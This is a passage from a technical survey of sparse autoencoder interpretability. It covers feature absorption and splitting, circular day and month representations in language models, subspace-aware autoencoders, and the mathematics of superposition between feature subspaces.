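Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

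In the running example, the sum in brackets, divided by the square root of the batch size, is 0.86 without absorption and 0.89 with full absorption. Full absorption therefore raises the sum while lowering the L1 penalty. But the sum is smallest at δ = 0.41, so minimising it alone would lead to partial absorption. The factor ρ² prevents this because it is zero when the directions are at right angles. Below δ = 0.41, only the cosine counteracts absorption, and the earlier OrtSAE design also penalises the cosine.

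Jin and colleagues trained each method five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and report these averages with 95% intervals:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Mean highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 |

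C2R's absorption rate is about two-thirds lower than Batch TopK's, and its reconstructed activations keep the model's output distribution just as close to the original. Matryoshka's absorption rate is about half of C2R's, with slightly worse reconstruction, although the paper describes C2R's rate as the best. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because their intervals overlap.

The evidence on splitting is much weaker. The count covers 26 letters, so the gap between 1.10 and 1.04 amounts to one or two letters with an extra latent, and C2R's interval overlaps every other method's. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods had the same score.

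The last column gives the usual measure of composition, which is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over all latents. C2R and OrtSAE penalise this similarity during training, so their low scores are partly a result of the penalty. A low score would also be a bad sign if the network had similar fine features, because the penalty would push their latents away from the true directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

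Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent below the top level has one parent and can fire only when that parent fires. An assigned child therefore can't absorb its parent completely, although a latent elsewhere in the tree still could. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct the activation from the top level alone, from the top two levels together, and so on. During training, unused latents are periodically moved to parents that need more children.

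On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so the children divide up their parent's cases. Tree SAEs also had far more parent–child pairs in which both decoder directions align with a probe for the child concept. This last comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their architecture was designed to satisfy that condition.

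Tree SAE seems promising for keeping a general latent while adding specific ones, but the evidence comes mostly from one layer of a small model. Its top level is a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct activations by itself, so we should expect hedging there, though neither Cao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues measured it. A tree also allows only one parent per latent, whereas Bricken and colleagues' latents for mathematical text had several parents.

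### Telling the causes apart

Finding out why latents have split requires tests on those particular latents, because a remedy can reduce splitting without revealing its cause. For example, penalising similar directions will give fewer similar latents whether or not the network has similar features. A split may also have more than one cause. The tests below are for one-dimensional features, since a feature that varies in a plane can also produce several latents.

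| Cause | Sign | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The network has fine features that the small dictionary merged | The narrow latents have different effects on the output | Remove the broad latent's direction from each narrow one. What remains still has its own effect on the output. |
| Composition | A narrow latent fires on a combination of features that also occur apart | Remove the parents' directions from the narrow one. What remains has little effect. |
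| Variation with no finer features | Many latents fire on small, separate sets of inputs with no describable difference | Replace the variation within each class with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and retrain. About as many latents appear. |
| Absorption | A general latent fails to fire on particular cases where a specific one fires | Find cases that a probe detects and the general latent misses. Ablating the specific latent changes the output there, but not after you remove the probe direction from its decoder. |
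| Hedging | A latent in a narrow dictionary mixes correlated features in both its encoder and its decoder | Add latents and continue training, next to an unwidened copy. The old latent's decoder loses part of a new latent's direction, which absorption would not cause. |

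## Testing whether split latents belong to one subspace

An autoencoder may also split a latent because the underlying feature varies in two or more dimensions. Each latent has only one decoder direction, so the autoencoder may cover such a feature with many latents, each for a small part of its range. If so, we should be able to find the subspace these narrow latents share.

### The circles for days and months

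In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features like this in autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in the plot for one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in the plots for others. In Mistral 7B, days and months also formed circles.

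The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component measures intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. This fits Bussmann and Leask's finding that the weekday latent in a small dictionary lies near the average of seven day latents in a larger one. The weekday latent would point along the cone's axis, and the day latents to points on its rim.

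Points that spread over a plane need not come from a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a place name, for example, and breeds of dog might each have their own direction and never occur together. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they score each plane in two ways:

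- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes them independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line.

An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

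They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Of the 144 month questions, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

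To change the day in Mistral and Llama, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane they found with the autoencoder also worked, though slightly less well than a plane fitted directly to the same layer's activations.

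This is good evidence that the model uses the plane to represent the day of the week in this task, but much weaker evidence that the plane holds one two-dimensional feature. The model could instead have seven features, one for each day, with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around the plane. Each day's activation h would have a dot product of 1 with its own direction w_i and 0.62 with the two nearest directions, so ReLU(w_i · h − 0.63) would be above zero only for day i. A later layer could then look up the answer from seven one-dimensional features, and patching the plane would work just as well. The irreducibility scores don't rule this out either, because seven points on a circle have strongly dependent coordinates and a line passes through at most two of them.

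### One feature or several

Separate features for the twelve months can also form such a circle, as Prieto and colleagues showed with word autoencoders. The circle is already in the data, since a principal component analysis of which months each passage mentions gives the same shape without any network.

They call features like these presence-coding, because a linear classifier can detect whether something is present. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear probe can recover, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. To show that value-coding features can produce a shape without correlations, they trained a small network to output the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only those coordinates lowered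 accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

Months that are close in the calendar also occur together more often in text, so co-occurrence can't show whether a language model's circle of months consists of separate features or represents a value that the model computes with. To distinguish these, one could train small models on text where January mostly appears with July but calendar questions keep their usual answers. A circle ordered by co-occurrence would support separate features, while one in calendar order would support a value that the model computes with.

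Another test is whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

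The shifts also seem not to affect how the model represents time of day. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that gave two possible days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

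They also steered the layer 2 activation around the circle at constant speed. The activations in later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, so the model seems to represent the days as seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

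These results are evidence against a continuous circle of time, but they don't rule out a two-dimensional feature, because such a feature might take only seven values. We would expect days of the week to look discrete, so colours or temperatures would be a better test. For days and months, we can be fairly confident that the plane affects the model's answers, but not that it holds a single feature.

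### Why one-dimensional latents tile a circle

Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. If the nearest decoder direction is at an angle θ to the activation, the smallest possible error is sin θ. To keep the error to 10%, θ can be at most 5.74 degrees, so each latent covers an arc of 11.48 degrees. Since 360/11.48 is about 31.4, covering the full circle takes 32 evenly spaced directions. Keeping the error to 1% takes 315 directions.

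Two directions at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly if their coefficients can be positive or negative. Latent activations can't be negative, but three directions 120 degrees apart are still enough if two latents can be active at once. Most autoencoders allow dozens of latents to be active at once, so a limit on the number of active latents would not force an autoencoder to tile a circle.

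The L1 penalty can still make tiling worthwhile. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions, and the autoencoder reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The average sum of the latent activations is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, but the penalty keeps falling towards the value for a single latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw a similar pattern in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss fell gradually as they added latents and levelled off only after they had added dozens.

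If the feature takes only seven values on the circle, seven latents can reconstruct it perfectly with one active at a time, and more would not help. The width at which a group stops splitting is therefore a clue to whether the feature is continuous, but not proof, because Makelov and colleagues showed that noise around a few fixed points can also cause splitting.

### The covering theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the circle calculation to features of any dimension. Let feature i lie in a subspace of dimension r_i, and consider its values of length t. The autoencoder reconstructs each value from at most k decoder directions, with an error of at most ε. If k is smaller than r_i, the number of directions N it needs satisfies

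$$N \geq C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r_i-k)/k}$$

where C does not depend on ε. If k is at least r_i, then r_i directions are enough for an exact reconstruction.

For a circle approximated with one direction at a time, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many directions. For a five-dimensional feature, the exponent is 4, and the same reduction increases the bound 10,000-fold. Allowing two directions at a time lowers that increase to about 32-fold. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign, so it counts lines rather than rays. Covering the circle to within 10% takes 16 lines, or 32 rays if the latents are nonnegative.

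The theorem makes fairly demanding assumptions. The feature's values must fill a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace, and the error limit must hold for every value, not just on average. Days of the week would fail the first condition if they are seven discrete states. The limit on k is even more restrictive. Dalili and Mahdavi also give a version for activations that contain noise and several features at once, but there k limits the total number of active latents. An autoencoder with 50 active latents would satisfy the limit on k only for features with more than 50 dimensions.

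Their second theorem is probably more relevant to real autoencoders, because it concerns the effect of the L1 penalty. As with the "blue square" latent, a direction halfway between two others can reconstruct a point along it with a smaller total activation, and therefore a smaller penalty, than the other two can.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding any new direction in the feature's subspace lowers the average loss in this way, even though the original directions already span it. The proof assumes that λ is below t/√r_i, that the feature's values are spread evenly over the sphere, and that the autoencoder finds the best latent activations for every input. The proof does not apply to TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

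### An autoencoder made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi also designed a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, that selects whole groups of latents. For each group g, the encoder multiplies h by a matrix E_g to get a short vector. SASA keeps the s groups with the longest vectors, sets the others to zero, and reconstructs the activation as

$$\hat h = \sum_{g\ \text{active}} D_g E_g h$$

The columns of D_g are the group's decoder directions. Coefficients inside an active group can be negative and are not penalised individually, so a group can represent a circle by spanning its plane, without needing many directions to tile it. A further penalty on the singular values of D_gE_g discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. In an idealised case with a single feature, every best solution provably uses one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

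In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an ordinary autoencoder had 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the top 12 accounted for 28% of their total activation. SASA had 8 groups that responded to month names, and the top two accounted for 67% of the groups' total size. Within the largest group, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

The difference between 77 and 8 comes mostly from counting different units. Each group has 8 decoder directions, so the 8 groups contain 64 directions, not far below 77. The complete ring within one group is better evidence that SASA keeps the months together. In prompts where Mistral gave month names a total probability of 86%, removing the subspace of the group that best detected months lowered that probability to 41%, while a random control had no effect.

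For GPT-2, SASA and the ordinary autoencoders had the same number of decoder directions and were trained on the same amount of text. The table compares SASA with whichever ordinary design did best on each measure.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
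| Identifying the member of a family, such as which month | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Recovery of the model's performance | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The last row shows the performance lost in reconstruction. SASA loses 1.3% of the performance that the activations provide, about four times the 0.3% that the best ordinary autoencoder loses.

Part of the gain on concept families comes from the scoring, which treats a group of six directions as one unit but scores ordinary latents one by one. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the group size from six to two, mean family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary result. Mean absorption for first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so group size explains little of the improvement on first letters. The test of which family member is present is fairer because it compared one group of six directions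 with up to six ordinary latents.

### Shattering, dilution and finding groups

SASA requires training a new autoencoder. For existing ones, we would need to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how ordinary autoencoders represent manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as circles, spheres and curved lines. They distinguish three outcomes:

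- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold, using no more latents than its subspace has dimensions.
- Shattering: different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents.
- Dilution: the active latents overlap a good deal from point to point, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They first trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds. With very few active latents per input, the manifolds shattered. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, and with more than that the manifolds became diluted. The right level of sparsity in this test therefore depended on the dimensions of the manifolds, which we don't know in a language model.

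Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and none achieved compact capture on average. Adding latents to a manifold's group kept improving the reconstruction even when the group had many more latents than the manifold's subspace had dimensions. They call this dilution. In the group for calendar years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. Whether this split is a failure depends on what we count as a feature. If the model represents the decade and the final digit separately, the autoencoder has described it well.

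To find groups without knowing the manifolds in advance, they looked at which latents fire together. Simple co-activation counts can mislead, because a latent that fires all the time fires together with everything. They therefore fitted an Ising model, which gives each latent a value s_i of 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and assigns every pattern of activity a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i c_i s_i\Big)$$

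The numbers c_i account for how often each latent fires. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j affect each other's chances of firing, controlling for the other latents. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, because the group's latents fire together. Shattering should give negative couplings, because when one latent fires, its neighbours usually don't. Dilution should give a mixture. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that latents belong to the same group.

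They compared five similarity measures on the three most relevant latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given another separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder cosines failed to separate them. With the Ising method, they also found a group for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text, which they had not been looking for.

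A test on nine latents is small, and Engels and colleagues did find the circles using decoder cosines. Both results can be right if the manifolds are split to different degrees. Neighbouring directions evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of 0.98 when there are 32 of them, 0.62 when there are seven, and zero when there are four. Cosines should therefore work for manifolds split into many latents and fail for the best-captured ones, which use few. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping latents after training unreliable even with Ising couplings, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

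### What tiling could do to large dictionaries

If new latents keep going to common manifolds, widening a dictionary may reveal few new features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as dividing N latents among features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving it n_i latents reduces its loss to n_i^(−β). When β is small, extra latents keep reducing a feature's loss slightly even after it has many.

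If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 29 times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

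The model assumes that different features have orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, so it leaves out absorption and superposition. Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for real networks. Their experiments give some reason for optimism, because the loss levelled off early on spheres where the points' lengths varied between 0.5 and 2. When every point had the same length, some dictionaries could use thousands of latents before the loss levelled off.

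The simple encoder is a likely reason. A latent that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.95 covers an arc of 36 degrees on a circle of radius 1. On a circle of radius 2 it covers 123 degrees, and on one of radius 0.9 it never fires. No fixed threshold selects the same narrow arc at every radius. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, since their first principal component measures intensity, so tiling may be less of a problem in language models than on ideal circles.

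### Directions that change while their span recurs

If several sets of directions describe a subspace equally well, autoencoders with different random starting weights may learn different sets. We would then expect individual latents to change between runs while the subspace they span stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. All were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

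For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. About 52% of latents, which they call stable, had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10%, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5%.

The unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs. The main directions of variation among unstable latents in one dictionary explained nearly as much of the variation among those in another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one run worked about as well in the others. This is decent evidence that unstable latents come from a particular region of activation space and are not just noise.

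However, the subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, is roughly 450 to 500, or about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two unstable latents in it may therefore be unrelated. The result would support a claim about days or months only if a much smaller group of latents spanned nearly the same plane in every run. One could check this with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two vectors to subspaces.

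Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how a small subspace could recur across runs. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 80 unrestricted and 20 in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. Directions from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspace they spanned was similar across runs.

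This example also shows that a recurring plane does not prove there is a two-dimensional feature. The data contained 20 separate one-dimensional features in the plane and no two-dimensional feature. We would therefore expect directions to change within a stable plane whether it held one two-dimensional feature or many one-dimensional ones, so the question about the circle of months remains open.

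Training on too little data can also make directions differ between runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary.

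When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% rather than falling to zero. The share also depends on the autoencoder's design. L1 autoencoders had less than 1% unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Before attributing changing directions to a shared subspace, researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with more data and another kind of autoencoder.

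## Rewriting superposition and splitting as overlap between subspaces

If a feature can occupy a plane, defining superposition by feature directions is too narrow. The natural generalisation is to assign each feature a subspace and measure how much the subspaces overlap. Split latents often seem to lie in the subspace of a single feature, so the same description might also explain splitting.

### The multi-dimensional model

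The model writes the activation as a sum of contributions from subspaces:

$$h = \sum_i V_i z_i$$

V_i is an m × r_i matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature i. The vector z_i holds the feature's r_i coordinates in that basis and is zero when the feature is absent. (Earlier, z_j meant the activation of a latent.) For a circle of months, V_i has two columns and z_i gives the month's position in the plane. If r_i is 1, V_i is the feature direction w_i.

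Engels and colleagues' multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis holds that activations are sums of many more than m sparse features, each low-dimensional and irreducible, in subspaces that are almost at right angles. Without the irreducibility requirement, the hypothesis would add nothing to the one-dimensional version, because a plane can always be rewritten as two lines.

To read feature i, we multiply the activation by the transpose of V_i:

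$$V_i^\top h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} V_i^\top V_j\, z_j$$

The first term is the signal and the rest is cross-talk, as before, but a matrix now replaces each dot product. The matrix's norm depends on the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The second is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share a line and meet at a right angle, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

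The cosines of these angles are the singular values of V_i^T V_j, the factors by which that matrix scales vectors along its main axes. The cross-talk from feature j is therefore never longer than z_j times the cosine of the first angle. For two lines, the only singular value is the absolute value of w_i · w_j, and we recover ordinary cross-talk. The angles depend on the metric we choose for activation space but not on the basis we choose within either subspace.

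In terms of subspaces, a set of features is in superposition if (1) for every feature i in the set, V_i^T V_j is nonzero for some other feature j in the set, and (2) a single decoder recovers all the vectors z_i to within the stated tolerance. We measure recovery by R², which compares the average squared length of the error with the total variance of z_i.

We also have to count the features' dimensions instead of the features themselves. Let R be the sum of all the r_i. If R exceeds m, some subspaces must overlap, and Bhalla and colleagues use this condition as their criterion for superposition of manifolds. For example, three planes in four dimensions must overlap because R is 6, even though there are fewer features than dimensions.

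### The least possible overlap between subspaces

The lower bound on total overlap also carries over from directions to subspaces. Let P_i = V_i V_i^T be the matrix that projects any vector onto subspace i, and let S be the sum of all the P_i. The derivation has four steps:

1. The trace of P_i (the sum of its diagonal entries) is r_i, so the trace of S is R.
2. S has m eigenvalues, none of them negative, which add up to R. As in the bound for directions, the sum of their squares is at least R²/m.
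3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the trace of S², which is the sum of the traces of P_i P_j over all i and j. Each of these is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between subspaces i and j.
4. A subspace's angles with itself are all zero, so the terms with i = j contribute R.

Subtracting R leaves the overlap between different subspaces:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \lVert V_i^\top V_j \rVert_F^2 \;\geq\; \frac{R^2}{m} - R = \frac{R(R-m)}{m}$$

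The left side sums all the squared cosines, counting each pair of subspaces twice. *Cross-Frame Potential* (Aceska and Kaczanowski, 2022) states the inequality behind step 2 for fusion frames, which are sets of subspaces that together span the space. *On the minimizers of the fusion frame potential* (Heineken, Llarena and Morillas, 2016) gives a version that also allows the subspaces to have different weights, and traces the idea to Casazza and Fickus. A set of subspaces meets the bound exactly when S is a multiple of the identity, which means the subspaces together cover every direction equally.

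This is the earlier bound for directions with R in place of n. Three planes therefore have the same minimum overlap as six lines, and we can't tell from the total whether a layer contains a few large features or many small ones.

The number of subspaces that fit at a given level of overlap does depend on their dimension. Engels and colleagues proved that at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\, e^{C m \delta^2 / r^2}$$

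subspaces of dimension at most r fit into m dimensions if no cosine between them may exceed δ, where C is a constant. The number still grows exponentially with m, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. Engels and colleagues suggest that, if this bound is close to the truth, networks have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible. Their upper bound is exponentially larger, though, so the real cost of an extra dimension could be much lower.

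### Three planes in four dimensions

A small example shows what changes when features are planes. No published source works it through, but every step follows from the definitions above. Start with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, like the three colours in the toy model:

$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Now let each feature have two coordinates, z_i = (a, b). Feature i adds (a, b) times the first number in u_i to the first two entries of the activation, and (a, b) times the second number to the last two. Then V_i^T V_j is the identity matrix times u_i · u_j, which is −1/2 for any two different features.

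Both singular values are 1/2, so both principal angles are 60 degrees. Each of the three pairs of planes contributes 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and counting every pair twice gives a total overlap of 3. Since R = 6 and m = 4, the lower bound is 6 × 2/4 = 3, so no three planes in four dimensions can have a smaller total overlap.

Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with z_1 = (−1, 0.2). The readings are:

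| Feature | Reading | ReLU on each coordinate | Threshold of 0.75 on the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | (−1, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the colour example, ReLU worked because the features were never negative, so all the cross-talk was negative and ReLU removed it. A feature that varies in a plane can have both positive and negative coordinates, so ReLU removes part of the signal and lets part of the cross-talk through. A bias of −0.5 would stop the cross-talk here, but it would also erase the 0.2 in feature 1. Choosing other bases for the planes doesn't help either, because the cross-talk can point in any direction within a plane.

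A threshold on the length of each reading works much better. When one feature is active with length a, its own reading has length a and the other two have length a/2. If active features have lengths between a_min and a_max, the threshold must be at least a_max/2 and below a_min, which is possible whenever a_max is less than twice a_min. The decoder keeps the whole reading or none of it, so it doesn't distort the feature's position in the plane. Keeping only the longest reading, as SASA would with one active group, works for any range of lengths.

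More ReLU units could have a similar effect. If active features always have length 1, each plane could have six latents at 60-degree intervals, each with a bias of −0.5. Cross-talk never exceeds 0.5 in any direction, so it wouldn't activate any of them. The latents in the active feature's plane would recover its direction to within three degrees. But each feature would then have six latents, so an ordinary autoencoder could split a feature to suppress interference.

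No decoder can identify two active features in general. Any two of the planes span all four dimensions, so every activation can be written exactly using any of the three pairs. If features 1 and 2 are both active with the same value z, the activation even equals that of feature 3 alone with value −z.

The planes can still be in superposition if the features are rare. Suppose each feature is present 5% of the time, independently, at a random point on a circle of radius 1. A decoder can check whether h lies in one of the planes, return the coordinates if it does, and return zeros otherwise. It gets an active feature wrong only when another is also active, which happens 9.75% of the time, so its R² is 0.90. The best linear decoder has an R² of m/R, or 2/3, however rare the features are, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the planes are in nonlinear superposition.

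### Block coherence

The general version of this limit comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, studied signals whose nonzero entries come in blocks. For blocks of size r, they define the block coherence as

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{r} \max_{i\neq j}\ (\text{largest singular value of } V_i^\top V_j)$$

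With an orthonormal basis for each block, they proved that two practical algorithms recover any k active blocks if

$$k r < \tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + r\right), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1c\right),$$

where c = rμ_B is the largest cosine between any two of the subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi use the second form. One of the algorithms repeatedly picks the block with the longest reading, refits all the blocks picked so far and subtracts the result. The other finds the values that reproduce h with the smallest total length.

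For the three planes, c is 1/2, so k must be below 1.5. The condition guarantees recovery when only one feature is active, and we have just seen that two active features are too many.

Treating each plane as a unit also improves the guarantee in wide layers. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions held 50,000 planes. By the overlap bound, some pair of planes would have a cosine of at least 0.022, so the condition could cover at most 23 active planes. If we treated the planes as 100,000 separate lines, some pair of lines would have a cosine of at least 0.015, and the condition could cover at most 33 active lines, or 16 planes.

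The condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, and it has to hold for every set of k features. As with directions, most inputs are easier than the worst one. The algorithms also require the subspaces as input, and nobody knows them for a language model.

### Four tests of the translation

So far the translation has worked well, but only for superposition. For it to explain splitting too, the overlap between the network's feature subspaces would have to determine when latents split. In four simple cases, it does not:

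| Case | Overlap between the network's features | What a wider dictionary does | Do the new latents span more dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | High | Stops splitting at five latents | No new latents |
| Circle in its own plane | None | Keeps splitting under an L1 penalty | No |
| General and specific feature at right angles | None | The specific latent absorbs the general one | No |
| Similar fine features | High | Separates them once it has room | Yes |

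The five features in the pentagon overlap heavily because they share a plane. Suppose only one is active at a time, always with value 1. An autoencoder with five latents can give each feature its own latent. To reconstruct a vector of length 1 from directions of length 1, the latent activations must sum to at least 1, and a single latent along the feature direction already achieves that minimum. A sixth latent therefore cannot lower the loss, however strongly the features overlap. If two features often occurred together, a latent for the pair could be worthwhile, but because of their co-occurrence rather than their overlap.

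If a circular feature i lies in a plane orthogonal to every other feature, V_i^T V_j is zero for every other feature j, so there is no interference between it and the others. An L1 penalty still favours covering the circle with many latents, as in the earlier calculation.

If an autoencoder uses 24 evenly spaced latents, the total squared overlap between their decoder directions is 24 × 22/2 = 264. Anyone who measured overlap between latents instead of features would therefore report heavy superposition in a network that has none. Barez and colleagues make the related point that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

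Dalili and Mahdavi's covering theorem also suggests that splitting does not require overlap between features, since its basic version involves no other features. When they add overlapping features, the overlap only increases the permitted error, so more overlap weakens their lower bound on splitting.

**Absorption.** In the earlier derivation, the directions for "starts with S" and "short" were at right angles, and full absorption still lowered the penalty. As absorption increases, the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions rises from 0 to 0.71, but the feature directions stay at 90 degrees. Absorption happens because one feature implies the other. If two features with these same directions never occurred together, there would be nothing to absorb.

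Overlap helps explain splitting when fine features have similar directions. Suppose two equally common features never occur together, have value 1 when present, and have directions with a cosine of 0.9. A narrow dictionary can represent both with one latent halfway between them. With λ = 0.2, the average loss when one of them is present is then about 0.235, compared with 0.19 if each has its own latent. Adding the second latent reduces the loss by only 0.045 per occurrence, while giving a latent to a feature that has none reduces it by 0.81. Separating the pair is therefore the better use of a latent only if their combined frequency is at least 18 times that of the feature without a latent. With a cosine of 0.5, the ratio falls to 3.6.

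So a dictionary should separate strongly overlapping features later than weakly overlapping ones, if they are equally common. The overlap can also differ between groups of features in one network. As Prieto and colleagues gave their word autoencoder more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. When a latent splits also depends on word frequencies, the penalty and the number of latents available.

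Dalili and Mahdavi found that changing only an autoencoder's sparsity can increase splitting twentyfold for some features. They generated activations from known subspaces and counted how many latents of a TopK autoencoder made up 90% of its contribution within a feature's subspace. When they cut the number of active latents per input from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for four-dimensional ones. Reconstruction also got worse, so the second autoencoder described the activations less accurately as well as splitting features more.

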